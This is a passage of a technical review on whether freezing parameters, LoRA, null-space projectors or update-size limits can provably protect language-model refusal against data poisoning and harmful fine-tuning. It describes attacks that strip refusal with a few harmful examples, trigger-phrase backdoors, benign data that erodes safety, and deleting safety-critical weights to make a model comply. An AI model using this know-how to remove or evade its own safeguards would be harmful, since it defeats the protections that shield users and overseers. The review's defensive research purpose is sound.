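# Can restricting which parameters fine-tuning may change give provable protection against poisoned data?

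## Fine-tuning, poisoned data and what a certificate says

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Companies use it to turn a general language model into a coding tool or a medical assistant. Developers also use it to produce aligned chat models, which follow instructions and refuse to help with serious harm, but fine-tuning can also remove that refusal. Anyone who can add examples to the fine-tuning data has some influence over the resulting model, and fairly few examples can be enough to change its behaviour. Poisoned data are training examples that an adversary has inserted, altered or removed to change the trained model.

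Some defences limit which of the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) fine-tuning may change, in the hope of preventing bad examples from altering whatever keeps the model safe. Others aim to prove mathematically that a bounded number of bad examples cannot change a specified output. Whether limiting the parameters can provide such a proof, or at least make one easier to obtain, depends on what the attacker wants, who runs the training and what the proof covers.

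### Fine-tuning as a map

Write θ₀ for the starting weights and D for the dataset, a collection of prompts paired with desired answers. Fine-tuning is a map M that takes both and returns new weights:

θ = M(D, θ₀)

In the usual case M repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that makes the answers in D more probable. M also includes the learning rate, the number of steps, the order of the examples, the random seed and anything else that affects the result. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained each model on each dataset with three different seeds. The share of harmful requests that the resulting models complied with differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26. A proof about M therefore has to fix the seed or cover all possible seeds.

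In full fine-tuning, M may change every parameter. The operator, the party that runs the fine-tuning, can instead choose a trainable set and freeze the rest. Training then leaves the frozen parameters unchanged, whatever D contains. The simplest way is to train some layers and freeze the others.

A more popular restriction comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

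W = W₀ + BA

Here B has d rows and q columns, A has q rows and k columns, and the rank q is small. (Most papers write r for the rank, but the poisoning literature also uses r for the attacker's budget.) Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero and A at random values, so their product is zero and training begins from exactly the original model. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 8 adjusts 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or about 0.39% as many.

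Hu and colleagues developed LoRA to save money and memory. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file that stores one customised version could shrink from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An adapter can still have a large capacity for change despite its small parameter count. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, the documentation of a commercial fine-tuning service, gives a very rough rule that LoRA works well as long as the adapter has at least as many parameters as the training answers have tokens (word fragments). By that rule, the single rank-8 adapter above has room for about 200 answers of 300 tokens each, and fine-tuning in practice adds adapters to many matrices at once.

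### What an attacker may want

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), makes the same distinctions. Availability poisoning is the least worrying for most operators because ordinary performance tests usually reveal it. Targeted and backdoor attacks pose similar problems for a defender, because in both the attacker wants a particular wrong output in particular circumstances and normal behaviour everywhere else.

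Loss of refusal is a different attack goal, which NIST lists under misuse enablement. NIST uses the term "fine-tuning circumvention" for attacks that remove refusal by modifying the weights. Harmful fine-tuning means fine-tuning on examples that teach an aligned model to comply with harmful requests, whether by intent or by accident. An attacker with this goal doesn't need any particular output, because a useful answer to any of thousands of harmful requests will do, in any wording. Proving that one output stays fixed therefore falls far short of proving that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

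Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight aligned chat models, using five ordinary, benign datasets such as general instructions, code and school mathematics. In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. To test whether these models had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, however, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the versions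 that still refused.

The information survives, but the step from information to refusal breaks. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran a similar probe on base models that had never had any safety training, and it separated the same prompts almost as well. The surviving information therefore seems to come from pretraining rather than from safety training. Still, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fully restored the safety of fine-tuned models by training on a single safety example, regardless of how many harmful examples the models had been trained on. That would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had erased everything refusal depends on.

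*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) proposes that harmless data can increase harmful compliance because benign fine-tuning can teach the same shift from refusing to complying as harmful fine-tuning. Its experiments used harmless questions reworded so that the aligned model tended to refuse them, paired with their original helpful answers. Training on these pairs raised harmful compliance, provided that the gap between the model's initial refusal and the supplied answer was large and that the model could not close it through some superficial cue. A filter that searches training data for harmful text would find none in such a dataset.

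The experiments by Cao and colleagues also give a first indication of how much restricting the trainable parameters helps. On the three instruction-style datasets, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34 to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA training and 54 to 84% after full fine-tuning, up from 0.7% before training. For Qwen3-8B, the ranges were 23 to 34% and 41 to 71%, up from 3.1%. Compliance rose less with LoRA, but the increase was still large. The two methods used different learning rates, so the choice of trainable parameters may not account for the whole difference.

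### How few examples it takes

The danger of fine-tuning on a handful of bad examples has been publicly known since at least January 2024, when a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described an attack that used ten harmful examples to override many of the safety guardrails of two models. The attack cost $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

In 2026, Lee and colleagues repeated this kind of attack on six openly available aligned models, using rank-16 LoRA adapters and 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples. Each model refused at least 91% of a standard set of harmful prompts before the attack, and at most 6% after fine-tuning on 100 examples. The number of examples the attack needed varied by model.

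In that experiment the harmful examples were the whole dataset, but poisoned examples can also work when mixed with much more clean data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, and mixed in poisoned examples in which a trigger phrase followed the request and the answer complied. The attack's success depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's service. In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

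This is a good reason to state an attacker's budget as a number of examples rather than a percentage. If an attack needs the same few hundred examples in a dataset of any size, an operator learns little from knowing that a defence tolerates "0.1% poisoned data".

### Who runs the training

A restriction on parameters is useful only if someone can enforce it. NIST groups public fine-tuning services and downloadable weights under one attacker capability, "model control". The two differ greatly when it comes to freezing parameters, and both differ from ordinary poisoning.

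An operator gathers a dataset from the web, users or contractors. Most of the examples are good, but a few are hostile or accidentally harmful. The operator trains with its own code, so it can freeze any parameters it likes, and an attacker who has access only to some of the data cannot unfreeze them. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "data poisoning" for attacks in which the victim trains with its own procedure.

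When a customer chooses the whole dataset, the provider trains the model on whatever the customer uploads, but it can still restrict which parameters change. Thinking Machines does this in effect, since it lets customers bring their own data, loss function and training loop but trains only LoRA adapters. Together AI, another host, uses LoRA by default but lets the customer switch to full fine-tuning with one setting, so the restriction is a convenience and not a defence. Providers have mostly relied on other measures. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the common ones: filtering the uploaded data, evaluating the tuned model and moderating its outputs in use.

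This situation lacks a trustworthy majority of examples. If the customer is the attacker, all of the data may be hostile, and a guarantee against five or fifty bad examples does not apply. The situation is also becoming rarer for closed models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Services for open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and modify) continue, but their customers can easily get around any restriction by downloading the same model and training it elsewhere.

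If an attacker holds the weights, nobody can enforce a restriction on which parameters they train, because freezing is an instruction in the training code and the attacker writes that code. Protecting released weights is a separate problem, with its own methods and limits.

Confusing these situations can make a result look much better than it is. A frozen layer that protects an honest operator from a contaminated dataset may do nothing against a customer who picks every example, and does nothing against someone with a copy of the model.

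### Budgets and certificates

To prove anything about poisoned data one has to say which datasets the attacker could have produced. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, use a standard definition. For a dataset D and a budget r, the possible datasets are

ℬᵣ(D) = { D′ : |D △ D′| ≤ r }

where D △ D′ contains the examples that are in one dataset but not in the other. With r = 5 the attacker can insert five examples, delete five, or do some of each. Replacing an example uses up two units, since one example disappears and another arrives. Papers that count a replacement as a single change are using a different budget, and one should check this before comparing their numbers.

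The definition puts no limit on what an inserted example may contain. Ghitu and Wicker also assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture, the dataset, the order of training and all settings. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, because a proof that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones.

A certificate is a proof that a stated property of the trained model holds for every dataset in this set. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on input x. The most common property is that the output doesn't change:

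for all D′ in ℬᵣ(D): f(x; M(D′, θ₀)) = f(x; M(D, θ₀))

The certified radius at x is the largest r for which we have such a proof. It may well be smaller than the number of examples an attacker would need, since proof methods use loose bounds at each step. One of the simplest certificates counts the votes of models trained on separate parts of the data, because r poisoned examples cannot flip a large enough majority.

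A certificate is useful even when the poison is already in the data. Suppose an operator's dataset contains at most r bad changes, and the operator doesn't know which they are. The clean dataset then differs from the operator's by at most r examples, so it is one of the datasets the certificate covers. A certificate computed on the contaminated data therefore guarantees that the model gives the output it would have given without the contamination. The operator doesn't need to find the bad examples, but r must be a correct upper bound on their number.

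A certificate of unchanged output can hold for a harmful answer if clean fine-tuning would itself have weakened refusal, as ordinary data did in 84 of the 138 cases above. Ruling out harmful answers requires certifying a different property, for example that no dataset in ℬᵣ(D) leads the model to produce an output from a given forbidden set.

Most evidence about defences is instead a measured attack success rate. Researchers choose an attack, poison the data with it, train the model and count how often the unwanted behaviour appears on test prompts. For instance, Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that switches the model's language, and measured the percentage of triggered generations in which the switch happened. The rate measures how well one attack worked against one training procedure. A single poisoned dataset that works is enough to refute a "for all" statement, so a high rate proves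 that the defence fails. A low rate proves very little, because the attacker may have a better dataset that nobody tried.

Souly and colleagues' pretraining results illustrate the difference. Their attack worked with 250 documents and failed with 100, but that doesn't show that a model is safe from 100 poisoned documents. In their smaller experiments, the number needed depended on how densely poisoned examples were packed into each training batch, and differently written documents might be more effective.

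The practical remedy is to test with an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. NIST describes how researchers studying defences against manipulated inputs, a related problem, broke 13 existing defences and then urged others to test new ones with purpose-built attacks instead of well-known ones. Adaptive testing makes a low attack success rate much more believable, but it covers only the attacks that particular testers find in the time they have, while the set ℬᵣ(D) contains every text that anyone could write.

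## What a restriction on the parameters proves by itself

A restriction on the parameters applies to every dataset in ℬᵣ(D), no matter how large the budget r is, so some facts about the trained model follow from the restriction alone.

Let Θ be the permitted set, which contains every weight setting the restriction allows. Training ends in Θ whatever the data, so a property shared by every setting in Θ holds for M(D′, θ₀) with every dataset D′. A restriction alone certifies a property only if every setting in Θ has it. If some setting lacks the property, the operator may still be safe, because perhaps no dataset within the attacker's budget leads training to such a setting. But proving that requires an argument about the data and the training procedure.

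Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) turn this test into a definition in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. A locally invariant domain is a connected region of weight space that contains the starting weights and in which every setting of the weights meets a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. The operator can then train on any data with any method and still meet the requirement by moving the resulting weights back into the region at the end. If the starting model meets the requirement, a region that contains only its weights qualifies, so a fully frozen model passes the test even though it learns nothing.

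Passing has one advantage over the certificates in the previous section, which compare a model with the one that clean training would have produced. If an output is the same throughout Θ, it is the original model's output, since θ₀ is in Θ. If that output is a refusal, the model will still refuse after fine-tuning on either clean or poisoned data.

### Frozen early layers

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's activations (vectors of numbers) into new ones. Suppose the operator freezes the first m layers and the table that turns tokens into vectors. Then for every input x and every θ in Θ,

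hₘ(x; θ) = hₘ(x; θ₀)

where hₘ is the activation after layer m. This is exact and holds for all inputs. One trap is that some models use a single matrix both to read tokens in and to score the next token, so training the output layer would change what the first layer receives.

Even if fine-tuning can change only the last matrix W, Θ contains a model that starts its answer to a given harmful request with "Sure". W multiplies the final activation h to produce a score for each possible next token. For any nonzero h, setting one token's row of W equal to h and all other rows to zero gives that token a score of ‖h‖² and every other token a score of 0. In practice, the fine-tuned models of Cao and colleagues complied with harmful requests while still distinguishing them internally. Freezing early layers can preserve that distinction, but the later layers may stop using it.

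Freezing only the later layers proves even less. The frozen layers still compute the same function, but training can change their inputs, so no activation on any particular prompt is guaranteed to stay the same.

### Updates that vanish on stored inputs

An operator can also train a layer while protecting its behaviour on chosen inputs. Inside the layer, a weight matrix W multiplies an incoming activation vector of d numbers. The operator runs the original model on prompts whose treatment should not change, records the vectors that reach W, and places them side by side as the columns of a matrix K. Any update with ΔW K = 0 leaves the layer's output on these vectors as it was:

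(W + ΔW)K = WK + ΔW K = WK

The protection extends to every weighted sum of the stored vectors (the span of K). Any such sum can be written as k = Kc for some list of weights c. Since ΔW K = 0, it follows that ΔW k = (ΔW K)c = 0.

A projector enforces the condition. The d by d matrix KKᵀ has d perpendicular eigenvectors of length one. Collect those with eigenvalue zero as the columns of U₀ and define

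P = U₀U₀ᵀ

If u is one of these eigenvectors, then KKᵀu = 0. Multiplying by uᵀ gives ‖Kᵀu‖² = 0, so uᵀK = 0, and therefore PK = 0. Training may now produce any matrix Δ at all, provided that the operator applies ΔP in its place:

(W + ΔP)K = WK + Δ(PK) = WK

The derivation uses no fact about the training data. However large Δ becomes, the outputs on K stay the same.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to edit single facts in language models while preserving others, which it represents by activations on about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to preserve refusal. Its method, GuardSpace, records activations on harmful prompts and builds P into the LoRA adapter, so that the layer adds BAP where ordinary LoRA adds BA. The condition ΔW K = 0 then holds for any A and B. *Preventing Safety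 Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies each gradient by the projector. Under plain gradient descent this has the same effect, but the optimiser Adam rescales each weight's step separately, and if it does so after the projection, ΔW K is no longer zero.

The argument for one layer extends to a whole model if the operator uses an exact projector on every trained matrix, built from activations at all token positions of the stored prompts, and freezes everything else. On a stored prompt, the first trained matrix then receives the same inputs as before training and gives the same outputs, so the next one also receives the same inputs, and so on up to the last layer. The model's next-token probabilities on that prompt are therefore exactly those of the original, whatever data it was trained on. This is a certificate with an unlimited certified radius.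 But because each generated token becomes part of the next input, the certificate covers only the first token of the answer unless the operator has also stored activations for the refusal that follows.

### A two-dimensional example

In one example, a model gives an input (x₁, x₂) the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It complies if the score is positive and refuses if it is negative. The starting weights are (−1, 0), and the only stored harmful request is (1, 0). The projector lets training change w₂ but not w₁, so the stored request keeps its score of −1 throughout training.

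Now fit w₂ by least squares to 100 clean examples with input (0, 1) and target 0, plus one poisoned example with the same input and target T. The best fit is the average of the targets:

w₂ = T / 101

The attacker chooses T, so w₂ has no upper limit. A slightly reworded harmful request at (1, 0.1) scores −1 + 0.1 × T/101, which is positive when T exceeds 1,010. At T = 10,100, the score is 9. The certified radius is unlimited at (1, 0) and zero at (1, 0.1), although the two inputs are close.

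The targets in language-model training are tokens, not arbitrary numbers, which may limit how far one example can move the weights. Calculating that limit requires knowing the data and the training steps.

Real models also change on inputs close to the protected ones. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) made 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B with the original code. The edits succeeded, but a score for leaving related, unedited facts unchanged fell from 89.5 to 69.0, close to the 67.9 that Fang and colleagues had reported. For refusal, Zhang, Yang and colleagues expect the protection to carry over to unseen harmful prompts if the stored ones cover enough patterns. This is reasonable and their experiments support it, but the proof doesn't cover it.

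### Approximate projectors and moving inputs

Restricting updates to the exact null space can prevent the layer from changing at all. If K contains d linearly independent columns, KKᵀ has no zero eigenvalues and P is zero. This happens easily, since 520 stored prompts of ten tokens each give K 5,200 columns, while a 4096 by 4096 matrix has only 4,096 input dimensions. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which uses the projector in reverse to protect general abilities during safety training, notes that stored tokens usually far outnumber dimensions and that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero.

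The usual remedy is to treat small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.01, and Niu and colleagues at 0.0005. *LibContinual* (2025) describes an older method that allows training in every direction whose singular value is within a fixed multiple of the smallest one. This method always leaves some directions trainable, even if the smallest value is not small.

It is easy to work out what this costs. With a cut-off τ, each stored vector k satisfies ‖Pk‖ ≤ √τ, so the layer's output on it can change by up to

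‖ΔPk‖ ≤ √τ ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the most that Δ can stretch a vector of length one. For τ = 0.01 that is a tenth of ‖Δ‖. Since nothing limits ‖Δ‖, an approximate projector alone guarantees nothing, even on the stored prompts. It needs a limit on the size of the update as well.

This may explain some of Suresh and Hariharan's results. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000, and large-scale editing also damaged refusal. They describe the protection as "bounded rather than unconditional". They also note that the theorem assumes the method has found the right activations to protect, and that K is a fixed snapshot of the model's initial knowledge.

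Changes in earlier layers cause a further problem. If the input to a layer moves from h to h + Δh while its weights move from W to W + ΔW, the layer's output before any nonlinearity changes by

WΔh + ΔW h + ΔWΔh

The null-space condition removes only the middle term. Peng and colleagues use a version of this decomposition, without the last term, to argue that limiting the weights alone cannot preserve safety. This claim is too general. On a fixed prompt, Δh can only come from weight changes in earlier layers, so if exact projectors constrain all of those changes, Δh is zero for stored prompts. But their argument applies when an earlier matrix trains freely, the projector is approximate or the prompt is new, and in practice at least one of these is normally true.

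Peng and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changing certain activations on harmful prompts. A penalty discourages such changes but doesn't forbid them, so it doesn't shrink the permitted set. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) penalises changes in a "safety circuit", a set of fewer than 2% of the model's internal features that they identify as driving refusal. They measure how much the circuit has changed with an "anchor loss", and state a theorem that if the final anchor loss is at most ε, the average probability of refusing harmful prompts changes by at most C√ε. The theorem assumes bounded activations and features that vary smoothly with the weights.

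Keeping the circuit's activations fixed is not enough, because retraining only the model's output matrix would leave them unchanged and could still turn a refusal into an answer. The bound needs the assumption that refusal depends only on the circuit, which Liu and colleagues treat as an empirical question. It also requires the anchor loss to be below ε, which must be checked after training.

Other methods protect directions in weight space along which a small step would most alter aligned behaviour. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove that fine-tuning can start out perpendicular to these sensitive directions and still drift into them, because the gradient turns as the weights move. Early in training the drift grows with the square of training time, and the loss of alignment with its fourth power. The proof has several assumptions:

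- the original model is optimal for the aligned behaviour;
- sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions;
- training follows the gradient continuously, for a short time;
- the curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes the weights towards the sensitive directions with at least some minimum strength.

Springer and colleagues confirmed the concentration in experiments, but consider the necessary curvature calculations too expensive for now.

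Their theorem describes training without a hard restriction. Removing the sensitive component from every step prevents the weights, by construction, from moving within the original sensitive subspace. But Springer and colleagues also warn that the sensitive directions can rotate as the other weights change, so a projector computed once at the start may end up protecting the wrong directions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) presents another method for protecting general abilities during safety training. The method recomputes its protected directions at intervals, but its justification for the projection holds only to first order, that is, for very small steps. The condition ΔW K = 0 is stronger in that it holds for updates of any size, but only on the span of K.

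### Limits on the size of the update

The operator can also keep the weights within a distance ε of where they started. Suppose that within this ball the output never changes by more than L times the change in the weights. L is called a Lipschitz constant, and it gives

‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)‖ ≤ Lε

for every permitted θ. If f gives the token scores and the leading token is ahead by more than 2Lε, no permitted update can overturn its lead. Unlike the null-space argument, this works for any input with a large enough margin, stored or not.

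Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove a limit on how much safety a model can lose when fine-tuning keeps its parameters within distance ε of their starting values. They define the safety gap as the model's average loss on safety data minus the lowest achievable loss. After fine-tuning, the gap is at most its starting value plus Lₛε, where Lₛ is a local Lipschitz constant for the safety loss. They assume that Lₛ exists and do not calculate it. The bound also covers only the average loss, which can stay low even if the model answers a few harmful requests.

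Calculating a usable constant is the hard part. Take a simple network in which each layer multiplies by a matrix and then sets negative numbers to zero. Each original matrix stretches vectors by at most a factor s, each update has size at most ε, and the input has length 1. Let eᵢ be the largest possible change after layer i. The layer passes on the earlier change, stretched by up to s + ε, and adds a new one of up to ε times the original activation, which is at most sⁱ⁻¹:

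eᵢ ≤ (s + ε)eᵢ₋₁ + ε sⁱ⁻¹

With e₀ = 0, this gives eᵢ ≤ (s + ε)ⁱ − sⁱ. For ε = 0.01, the bound grows as follows.

| Layers | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 52 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 743 million |

With s = 2, the same worst-case reasoning would allow activations to reach 2³², or about 4.3 billion, so the relative change is only 17%. Real activations and the margins between tokens are far smaller than that. To guarantee a change below 0.1 after 32 such layers, ε would have to be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹², which would effectively freeze the model. Actual language models have skip connections and normalisation steps that change these figures, but worst-case factors still multiply from layer to layer.

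A provider can at least prove to outsiders that it respected such a limit. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) presents cryptographic proofs that show an update was small, low-rank or sparse without revealing the weights. For GPT-2, the proof was 1.7 megabytes and took 10.5 milliseconds to check. It certifies how the parameters changed but not how the model behaves, as the paper notes.

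### Finding regions that pass the test

A restriction chosen because it seems to protect safety usually leaves harmful settings in Θ. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on an ordinary task and attacked it with four kinds of harmful prompt. Their safety score, where lower is safer, was 53.84 with nothing frozen. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the parameters, chosen for their relevance to safety, lowered it to 33.95, 21.44 and 18.43. The models that still gave harmful answers were in Θ, even though no attacker had tried to steer training towards such answers.

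One can instead start from the property and look for a parameter region where it always holds. In the two-dimensional example, keeping w₂ between −9 and 9 guarantees refusal at (1, 0.1), where the score can then be at most −0.1, but not at (1, 0.2), where it could be as high as 0.8.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do this for neural networks. They give each weight an interval, calculate the worst output that any combination of weights within the intervals could produce, and enlarge the intervals as far as the requirement allows. After training, the operator clips every weight back into its interval. *SafeAdapt* (2026) uses similar intervals in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to choose actions. It certifies that the model's preferred action in each listed critical state stays within a set of safe actions throughout later training. This is closer to certifying safety, but it requires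 someone to list the critical states, and nobody can list every harmful request.

The interval method's bounds also loosen as networks get deeper and wider. Early layers contribute most to the looseness, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that these layers can end up effectively frozen. In their language-model experiments, they certified only a single linear layer on top of frozen embeddings (the vectors a model uses to represent text). They trained a hate-speech classifier of this kind on one dataset, updated it on five others, and obtained useful lower bounds on its accuracy on the first. The underlying language models did not change, and the classifiers produced labels rather than text.

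## Freezing the layers that seem to carry safety

Freezing layers usually leaves harmful models in the permitted set Θ, so the operator relies on training not to reach them. The choice of layers could therefore matter a lot. Several research groups have tried to find the parameters that refusal depends on, so that an operator can freeze those and train the rest.

### Finding the parameters behind refusal

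Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for an unbroken band of layers. They first compared the model's internal vectors for malicious and normal queries at each layer. They then located the edges of the band by rescaling the parameters of particular layers and measuring over-rejection, the refusal of harmless questions that sound dangerous. According to *Surgery* (2026), which compares several such methods, the band runs from layer 6 to layer 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from layer 6 to layer 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat. Both models have 32 layers, numbered from 0.

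Other measures pick out different layers. A defence called T-Vaccine selects roughly the first 20 layers, based on the size of the gradients that harmful examples produce at each layer. *Surgery* concludes that the methods largely agree on the importance of early and middle layers, but one method selects seven layers and another about 20, so the agreement is loose. *SLDR* (2026) adds that earlier measures don't capture the direction of a layer's effect. In its scaling test, strengthening some layers raised refusal and strengthening others lowered it, so a layer can be highly relevant to safety because it reduces refusal.

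Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched for individual weights, which they call neurons. Let L be the model's loss on harmful requests paired with refusals. Setting a weight w to zero changes L by about −w · ∂L/∂w, so they gave each weight the score

I(w) = average over examples of |w · ∂L/∂w|

Weights that score high for refusal can also matter for other tasks. When Wei and colleagues deleted the top-scoring weights of Llama-2-7B-chat, its accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% to about 35%. They then computed a second score on ordinary instructions and selected only the weights that ranked high for safety but not for general ability. Deleting these weights, which made up less than 3% of the total, caused the model to comply with nearly all harmful requests while its accuracy stayed above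 50%.

They also trained a probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Probes on more than half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But when both kinds of deletion left the model equally accurate, deleting the heads with the most accurate probes damaged refusal less than deleting the selected weights. Many parts of the model carry information about harmfulness, but they don't necessarily produce the refusal.

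### Freezing a band of middle layers

Li and colleagues used their finding to build a defence, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT). SPPFT blocks the gradients of the safety layers during fine-tuning, so those layers keep their original weights while all the others are trained. In their experiments, it preserved much more of the model's safety than full fine-tuning did, without hurting its performance, and needed less computation.

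What this result shows depends on the kind of training data used. The 2024 abstract describes the threat as "non-malicious backdoor data or normal data". The conference version, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, uses the broader term "fine-tuning attacks", but Lee and colleagues describe the published tests as using backdoor or ordinary instruction data, not harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Preserving refusal through ordinary training is useful, but easier than preserving it when the examples directly teach compliance.

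Such differences in testing are common. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, looked at 24 recent defences and found that over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used.

Freezing a middle band also has the same weakness as freezing any later layers, because training can still change the inputs to the frozen layers. If layers 0 to 5 can change, a harmful request might no longer look harmful by the time it reaches layer 6.

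### Freezing individual weights

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the weights with the highest safety scores preserves the model's refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, and counted how many of 100 harmful prompts the model answered without a standard refusal phrase.

With 100 examples, the rate was 94% with nothing frozen, 94% with 48% of the weights frozen, and 89% with 67% frozen. Freezing had a clear benefit only with the smallest dataset of 10 examples, where the rate fell from 53% to 34% and then 23% at the same levels of freezing. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. Even the benefit at 10 examples is hard to interpret, because the comparison has no control with the same number of randomly chosen weights frozen. Having fewer trainable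 weights might have slowed the damage, whichever weights were frozen.

Kim and colleagues, whose freezing experiments on Llama-2-7B only partly preserved safety, argue that single weights are the wrong units to freeze because each weight matrix spreads safety information over many entries. They therefore rewrote each matrix in new coordinates, built from the main directions of the model's activations on safety examples, and froze the 10% of coefficients to which the safety loss was most sensitive. This gave a safety score of 14.67 (lower is safer), compared with 18.43 from freezing 50% of the original weights. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao et al., 2025) instead separates safety neurons from "foundation neurons" before fine-tuning. Both methods are designed for training on ordinary downstream tasks, so it is unclear how well they work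 when the data directly train the model to comply with harmful requests.

### Finding the depth at which refusal recovers

Lee and colleagues examined this question for layer freezing in October 2026. Their six models were Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (which is built on Llama), OLMo-2 in 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They repeated each attack with three random seeds and usually tested the resulting model on 100 harmful prompts. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was fluent and contained a recognised refusal phrase near the start. They separately used the Llama-Guard classifier to judge whether each answer was unsafe.

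To choose which layers to freeze, they first attacked each model with nothing frozen and then used activation patching to see where its refusal could be recovered. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the original and the attacked model the same tokens.
2. After a chosen layer, replace the attacked model's activations with those of the original, for the whole prompt and for every token generated afterwards.
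3. Let the attacked model's remaining layers finish the computation, and record whether it refuses.
4. Repeat this at other layers.

Refusal returned abruptly as patching moved to later layers. In one set of runs on Llama, the refusal rate was 0 to 5% with patching at layer 12, 77 to 91% at layer 15, and 90 to 93% at layer 18. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the first tested layer where refusal reaches at least half the rate obtained by patching the last layer.

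As a control, the researchers tested whether any foreign activations would disrupt the model enough to make it refuse. They patched in the original model's activations from a harmless prompt, and Llama refused at most 10% of the time, which ruled this out. Patching activations from a different harmful prompt into the middle layers restored about half of the refusals.

Patching at the transition depth therefore restores refusal even though all the layers above it keep their attacked weights. This suggests that the important damage lies at or below that depth, and that freezing those layers would prevent it.

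### The same attack with the lower layers frozen

Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to the measured depth and ran the attack again with 100 harmful examples. In Llama, these were layers 0 to 17, the first 18 of 32. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model, which separates the effect of which layers are frozen from the effect of training fewer parameters. The table gives percentages, with ranges over the three seeds.

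| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before attack | Refusal after attack, lower layers frozen | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, lower layers frozen | Unsafe answers, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 96–97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 | 89–92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 | 84–88 |
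| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 89–96 |
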